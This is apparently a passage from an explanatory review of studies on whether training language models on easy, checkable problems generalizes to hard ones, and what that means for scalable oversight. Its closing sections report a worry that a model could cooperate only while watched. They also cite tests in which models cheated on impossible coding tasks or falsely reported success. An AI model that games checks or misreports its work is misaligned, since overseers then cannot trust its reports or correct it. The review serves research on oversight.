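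For Llama-2-70b, the SGR falls from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones, a difference of 0.9 points of accuracy, or about five questions. The order of the scores makes sense and is nearly the same for both models, so the decline is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The third- and eighth-grade examples come from ARC, while the others come from MMLU, as does the test, so some of the loss may be due to the examples' source rather than their difficulty.

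The paper's best-known chart shows the Mixtral scores but leaves out the score with no examples. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, on Ai2's website, Hase (2024) described the model's results on college questions as almost as good after third-grade examples as after college ones. That is a fair description of the accuracies, 52.8% and 55.2%. But the model already scored 48.6% with no examples, so third-grade examples produced about 64% of the improvement that college examples did. On Qwen-72B and the chat version of Llama-2, scores with third-grade examples were within a point of those with college examples.

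### When easy labels are cheaper or cleaner

The comparisons so far use equal numbers of easy and hard examples, all with correct labels. In practice, hard questions cost more to label and experts mislabel more of them, so the team tested the effect of each problem.

They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 40 easy examples cost the same as 20 hard ones. They trained linear probes on 10 to 320 examples and compared sets of equal cost. Easy examples usually gave better accuracy on hard questions. The first version of the paper lists two exceptions, ARC ranked by kind of thinking and StrategyQA, where hard examples came to match or beat easy ones as the budget grew. The factor of two is a guess. The team supports it by noting that MMLU has about twice as many high school questions as college ones, but this is only indirect evidence of cost.

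To test the effect of labeling errors, they gave wrong labels to some share of the easy examples and to twice that share of the hard ones. On MMLU, the only dataset they report for this test, easy examples became the better training data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Those error rates are high but plausible, since experts get an estimated 10% of MMLU wrong, and at least 28% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

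This may be the paper's most practical result. Labeling budgets are usually fixed, so labeling more of the cheaper examples can be the better choice even if each one is slightly less useful.

### Why would easy examples help?

Ten third-grade questions contain no college physics, so the model must have learned what it needs to answer a college question somewhere else. Hase and colleagues think it learned this in pre-training, its initial training on text. In their view, easy and hard examples work about equally well at drawing out knowledge and skills the model already has.

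Qwen-72B's accuracy on hard StrategyQA questions rose from 55.7% with no examples to 85.1% with easy ones, and the team suspects that the model had already trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. The idea that easy examples draw out what a model already knows also fits RuleTaker's trouble with long chains of rules. RoBERTa was a much smaller model and had probably learned little about chaining rules before its fine-tuning, so short examples had less to draw out.

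The examples might teach the model only the format, such as that the answer should be one of four options. In the first version of the paper, the team rejected this explanation because ARC examples helped with MMLU questions, which come from a different source. That argument was weak, because they used the same prompt layout for both. For the published version, they ran a proper control by having ChatGPT write trivial questions in the same format, such as "What do we use to wash dishes?" with the options broom, shovel, soap and hammer. If only the format mattered, these should work as well as real exam questions.

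They didn't quite. On hard MMLU questions, Llama-2-70b scored 48.8% with no examples, 52.7% with trivial ones, 54.0% with easy ones and 53.6% with hard ones. Across two models and two datasets, the best real examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin in three cases out of four. The most striking result was on StrategyQA, where the team left out the worked reasoning. Hard examples took Llama-2-70b from 60.9% to just 61.0%, while easy ones took it to 67.5%. Both had the same format, so format can't be the whole story. (The SGR here would be in the thousands of percent.)

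Still, the trivial questions produced between 55% and 75% of the gain from easy examples in the four cases, somewhat more than the "somewhere around half" that Hase estimated on AXRP. The score with trivial questions on college MMLU was 52.7%, slightly above the 51.3% that Llama-2-70b reached with third-grade science, though the two figures come from separate runs. This makes the headline result less surprising, because third-grade science may help with college science for much the same reason that trivial questions do.

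In Hase's account, examples push the model both to answer truthfully and to treat the task as a particular subject, such as biology, while trivial questions only push it to answer truthfully. That is plausible, but trivial questions with correct answers show the model both the format and the goal of being right. Testing the same questions with wrong answers would have helped to separate these two effects.

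### The case for hard examples

Two years earlier, Clark had co-written a paper that recommends nearly the opposite. *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) proposes prompting a model with the worked examples that have the most reasoning steps. On GSM8k, the eight examples chosen this way averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 2.8 for random ones. Replacing random examples with complex ones raised the share of test problems solved from 49.7% to 55.4% for the version of GPT-3 tested, and from 60.4% to 66.6% for Codex, a related OpenAI model.

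Longer examples also make a longer prompt, which might help on its own. So the team compared 8 nine-step examples with 24 three-step examples, both totaling 72 steps. The model still scored higher with the nine-step examples, 58.5% against 51%. The team also applied the idea to the model's answers, generating 50 solutions to each problem and taking a majority vote among only the longer ones. This gave a further small gain, for example 0.3 points for Codex on GSM8k.

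The two papers are partly compatible because they address different questions. Fu and colleagues wanted the highest score and assumed that somebody could write out solutions to complex problems. Hase and colleagues asked how much performance is lost without such solutions. In Hase and colleagues' GSM8k test, hard examples beat easy ones on hard problems by 4.5 points, so someone who has good hard examples should use them. The tasks differ too, since Fu and colleagues studied only those that need several steps, where Hase and colleagues found easy examples weakest.

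But the results still conflict on GSM8k as a whole. Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b on problems of every difficulty, and it scored 45.8% with easy examples and 45.4% with hard ones. In a similar comparison on 200 problems, Fu and colleagues measured 43.0% with simple examples and 58.5% with complex ones. The two groups used different models. They also chose examples differently: Fu and colleagues picked the most complex ones available, while Hase and colleagues drew their hard examples at random from all those with six or more steps. Either difference could explain some of the gap, but nobody has tested which does.

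Fu and colleagues contradict themselves about which problems the complex examples improved. In their text, they report that complex examples only matched simple ones on hard problems and did better on easier ones. In the caption of the accompanying chart, they write that on GSM8k each kind of example worked better on problems of similar complexity. Hase and colleagues' results agree with the caption, since easy examples did better than hard ones on easy problems, 68.3% to 62.3%, and worse on hard problems.

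*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested tasks that combine several simple skills. Adding examples of the separate skills usually lowered accuracy, while adding examples of the combined task raised it. This supports Fu and colleagues for tasks that are hard because they require combining steps.

The choice between easy and hard examples matters less when prompting newer models to solve maths problems. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that worked examples, including ones chosen for complexity, rarely beat a plain instruction to reason step by step on models such as Qwen2.5. The examples mainly showed the model how to lay out its answer. Older models like Llama-2-7b still solved more problems with examples. The choice between easy and hard data matters more in training, where the method also affects the result. In *Can Large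 Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved results on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning.

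## Does this make it easier to supervise models on tasks people cannot judge?

Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought." Their argument goes from exam questions to tasks that nobody can mark:

1. When people know the answers to both easy and hard questions, training on the easy ones improves a model's accuracy on hard questions nearly as much as training on the hard ones.
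2. The same holds for questions whose answers nobody knows.
3. Developers can therefore train a model on tasks they can check and get nearly the model they would have had if they could check everything.

The experiments support the first claim, at least for multiple-choice science, but the second is an extrapolation. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a model trained on easy examples can match one trained on hard examples and still do badly. Llama-2-70b got nearly half the college questions wrong with either kind of example, and a supervisor who couldn't mark the answers would have no way to tell which ones were wrong.

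### Questions with known answers

The team had to mark the model's answers to hard questions, so they could use only questions that somebody had already answered. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to cases where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific questions. They defend the range they tested by pointing out that it runs from third grade to college, while OpenAI researchers working on a related problem had described third to twelfth grade as a huge leap. This answers the complaint that the gap between easy and hard questions was small, but it doesn't show that the results would hold for questions nobody can answer.

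Questions with published answers may also be in the text a model trained on, and Hase and colleagues could not rule this out. If a model has memorized the answers to hard questions, a few easy examples may be enough to get it to produce them. Training on easy questions would then look as good as training on hard ones, for a reason that doesn't apply to new problems. They recommend repeating the work with private questions, or with questions newer than the model's training data.

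### Drawing out knowledge or teaching something new

On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Hase what the results mean for a model that has to run a company. If easy examples only bring out what a model already knows, exam results may be a poor guide to a job that no model has learned. The results could also be good news, if models know much more than they show and need only a little help to use it.

Hase replied that this depends on the use. If developers already believe a system can do the task and only need to steer it, he finds the results promising. If the task is truly new, he thinks the relevant evidence is older research on whether neural networks can combine known skills in new ways, and they often failed to. This distinction is sensible, but a supervisor may not know which case applies, because when nobody can judge the work, it is hard to find out whether the model can already do it.

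Later work suggests that models contain a lot of knowledge that doesn't show in their answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a training method that needs no human labels. Much as REFLEX looks for consistent beliefs, the method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It then trains the model on them. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way scored about as well on average as a version trained with human labels, though it did worse on maths and code. This supports Hase and colleagues' view that models learn most of what they need in pre-training.

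### Clean labels or noisy ones

In 2023, OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns published experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, which is how well a strong model does when trained on a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model stands in for an AI system more capable than people.

Hase explained on AXRP how easy-to-hard training differs from weak-to-strong training. Suppose a labeler gives a probability to each of four answers. On a question they are sure about, they write 1, 0, 0, 0, and on one they can't answer, 0.25 for each. Easy-to-hard training uses only the questions the labeler is sure about, while weak-to-strong training uses all of them, so many of its hard questions have wrong labels. According to Hase, OpenAI also ran some easy-to-hard tests, which gave better results than its weak-to-strong ones. He suspects clean labels are the reason.

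He also noted that the OpenAI team's results seemed to depend on stopping the fine-tuning at the right point, whereas his own team could keep training on easy data and performance on hard questions would go up. This is an advantage because a supervisor without hard labels can't tell when to stop. But easy-to-hard training requires labelers to recognize which questions they can't answer correctly. If they are overconfident, some of the questions they treat as easy will have wrong labels.

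The two teams' headline percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI measured improvement over the weak model and Hase and colleagues measured it over the strong model with no training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak model scores 40% and the untrained strong model 60%. Training on imperfect labels raises the strong model to 70%, and perfect labels would raise it to 75%. The imperfect labels then recover (70 − 40) / (75 − 40), or 86% of the gap, by OpenAI's measure, but (70 − 60) / (75 − 60), or 67%, by Hase's. Hase's baseline is more informative when the strong model already does better than its supervisor, because the 20 points between 40% and 60% don't come from supervision.

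### Hard for people or hard for models?

Kordi and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion after ranking questions by how hard they are for models. For each of six benchmarks, they collected the published results of more than 4,000 models. They then used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to estimate a difficulty βᵢ for each question and an ability θⱼ for each language model. The chance of a correct answer is:

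P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(βᵢ − θⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty matches its ability, and an 88% chance if the question is two units easier.

The team divided each benchmark into ten bins by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and the models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the largest Qwen model did well on the next easiest bins, but its results quickly got worse in the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered scores on easy ones.

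The pattern varied between benchmarks. Training on GSM8k carried over moderately well across difficulty levels in the Qwen models but hardly at all in the Llama models. On ARC, training on any difficulty bin, easy or hard, made almost no difference, so that result doesn't really count against easy data.

Kordi and colleagues also used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, while Hase and colleagues' earlier study mostly used a base model without that training. Examples bring out less additional ability in an instruction-trained model, and further fine-tuning can damage the model. Some of the bins were small, with only 117 questions each on ARC. These differences could explain part of the disagreement.

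Kordi and colleagues attribute much of it to the choice of difficulty measure. The number of reasoning steps correlated with their ranking at 0.49 on GSM8k, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Questions that are easy for people therefore include many that are hard for models, so training on them covers a wider range of difficulty for the model than the word "easy" suggests.

But people can label only what they understand, so the relevant measure for oversight is how hard a question is for people. A supervisor also couldn't use the Rasch ranking on questions without known answers, because it requires marking thousands of models' answers first. The study therefore doesn't refute Hase and colleagues' result, but it suggests when that result might fail. If the tasks people can't judge are also much harder for models than anything people can label, the training data will contain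 nothing close to them in difficulty, and easy labels may help little. This seems quite likely for new scientific research.

The same distinction helps make sense of *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), which used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times, a program rewards the correct attempts, and the model learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so problems it already solves soon stop being useful.

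Pikus and colleagues trained models on a tenth of the GSM8k problems. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points when trained on the problems it failed most often and 8.3 points when trained on those it failed least often. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out much weaker, gained almost as much from the easiest problems (36.5 points) as from the hardest (40.3 points). On a much harder maths contest with 15 questions, only training on the hardest problems raised Qwen3-4B's score, from 33.3% to 40.0%, a difference of one question.

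The study suggests that, among the questions people can mark, supervisors should choose the ones the model gets wrong. It doesn't show that supervisors need labels for questions they can't mark, because most adults can check the answers to GSM8k problems.

### Training a judge on easy problems

Supervisors could also use labels on easy problems to train a judge for the model's work. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, start from the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. They trained reward models, which score solutions, on MATH problems of levels 1 to 3 and also used them on the harder levels 4 and 5. Some of these models scored each step of a solution.

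The team first used the scores to weight a vote. A model wrote up to 1,024 solutions to each problem, and each solution's final answer counted in proportion to its score. This gave 52.5% on a test covering all five levels, compared with at most 46.0% for a plain majority vote among 256 solutions. The advantage was larger on the hard problems.

They then used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The table shows its accuracy when it wrote one solution per problem.

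| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, with known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning on all problems, for comparison | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that 34.0% beats 33.0%, the previous best result for a model trained on every level. But nearly all the improvement came from easy problems. On the hard ones, accuracy rose by 1.1 points, or about three problems out of roughly 260. Their evidence that the judge helps choose between solutions is much stronger than their evidence that it helps train a model to solve hard problems.

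Training on easy problems also helped in programming. A judge trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs that Code Llama, a Meta model with 34 billion parameters, wrote for each problem. The share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 6.0%, with one program per problem, to 10.7%. The number of competition-level problems solved rose from one to three out of 100.

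Maths and programming are favourable cases, because a solution is right or wrong and often consists of steps that resemble those in easier problems. Even there, picking the single solution that the judge scored highest worked less well than the weighted vote. Sun and colleagues suspect that some solutions scored well because of the judge's mistakes.

### Reasoning models

Reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark is now a common way to train models to reason. It depends on the same hope, that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to harder ones. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) gives a clear example of how that can fail.

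They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a puzzle in which the model sees a function's code and one of its outputs, and must find two inputs that produce that output. The training outputs had four to six characters. On new functions of the same difficulty, the model got about 90% right, usually by working backwards through the code. It stayed above 80% when asked for three to six inputs. The largest change was to functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, where it got 6% right. In the harder tests, it often switched from working backwards to guessing whole strings, and most failures were loops of guesses that continued until it ran out of space.

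Someone who checked only the training problems would have seen high accuracy and a sensible method. Pang and Wang's remedy was to mix in functions for which each output has just one possible input. These puzzles weren't clearly harder and looked less like the test, but they nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards and greatly improved its results on the harder puzzles. So two sets of easy problems can produce the same accuracy in training but very different methods on harder problems. The experiment used one small model and an artificial puzzle, and larger models with broader training may be more robust.

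Other recent studies suggest that training on a range of difficulty is safer than training on easy problems alone. In *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained on easy counting problems failed on harder ones, while models trained on a mixture did about equally well at each level. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture that included simple problems generalized to problems more complex than any in training, but models trained only on very simple problems did not. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training on hard problems widened the range of problems a model could solve in several attempts, but that with prolonged training the model gradually lost the ability to solve easy ones.

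Difficulty mattered much less in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), where training on grade-school problems and training on very hard ones gave final scores within two points of each other. But the models in that study learned from a stronger teacher model, which people supervising the most capable systems would not have.

Clark's older interest in sound explanations also bears on supervision. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined training with few problems, noisy rewards or stand-ins for a correct reward. The models that improved on new problems wrote reasoning that supported their answers, while the others often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't justify them. The researchers interpret this as memorizing. Checking a model's reasoning on easy problems might therefore give a supervisor some warning that it won't do well on hard ones.

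### Right answers and honest behaviour

All these studies measure whether a model gives the right answer. Oversight is also supposed to ensure that the model behaves well when nobody can check. Filan raised the worry that a model might learn to cooperate with people only as long as cooperation serves some other goal. Such a model would behave perfectly on every task its supervisors could check, so they could not use their labels to tell it apart from an honest model.

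Hase accepted that values may differ from maths and biology. Pre-training pushes a model to learn facts about the world, but it is less clear that it makes a model share people's values. He said that results on values might be worse, and that researchers should test this by giving a model incomplete feedback on what people care about and then examining its behaviour in cases the feedback left out. That test would be useful, but it again requires cases that people can judge.

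Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured part of this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested whether methods that use easy labels, or none, pick out the truth when something else is more noticeable. For the easy-label method, they trained a linear probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8k problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 points. On statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, almost all the methods sorted claims more by political leaning than by accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy.

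The easy-label probe's one good result was with Llama 3.1 70B, where it ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87% of the time, however few malicious examples were available. Chance is 50%. With the 8B version, this fell to 67%. Canavan and colleagues found no method that worked reliably across their tests, and they warn that a supervisor without correct labels might not notice a failure. Their test was severe, since comparing numbers is much further from word problems than high school science is from college science. They also left out fine-tuning and didn't let the models reason before answering.

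Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the problem to a leading plan for making very capable AI safe, which is to have AI agents do much of the safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that this research could produce convincing but wrong conclusions even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it.

They are concerned with tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers might instead train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known, and hope that it learns enough to design better experiments. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried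 over, because they would have to judge the new experiments, which they can't do.

This argument shows that such a transfer would be hard to confirm, but it could still happen. The difficulty is still a serious problem when people use the research to decide whether a dangerous system is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. They also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

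They suggest that researchers could either understand generalization well enough to predict it without measuring it, or find better ways to judge the hard task itself. For example, they could split the task into parts that people can check, as an entailment tree does for a science question. However, some parts would still be difficult to judge, and the parts may not be independent. Ten studies might all find a model safe while relying on the same assumption about how models work. If that assumption has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 20% chance that all ten fail together, and an eleventh study that relies on it wouldn't reduce that chance.

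One experiment they propose would test agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ends. People would know the results, but the agents could not have memorized them. This would fix the contamination problem in Hase and colleagues' experiment and replace exam questions with real research, though it would still cover only research that people were able to finish.
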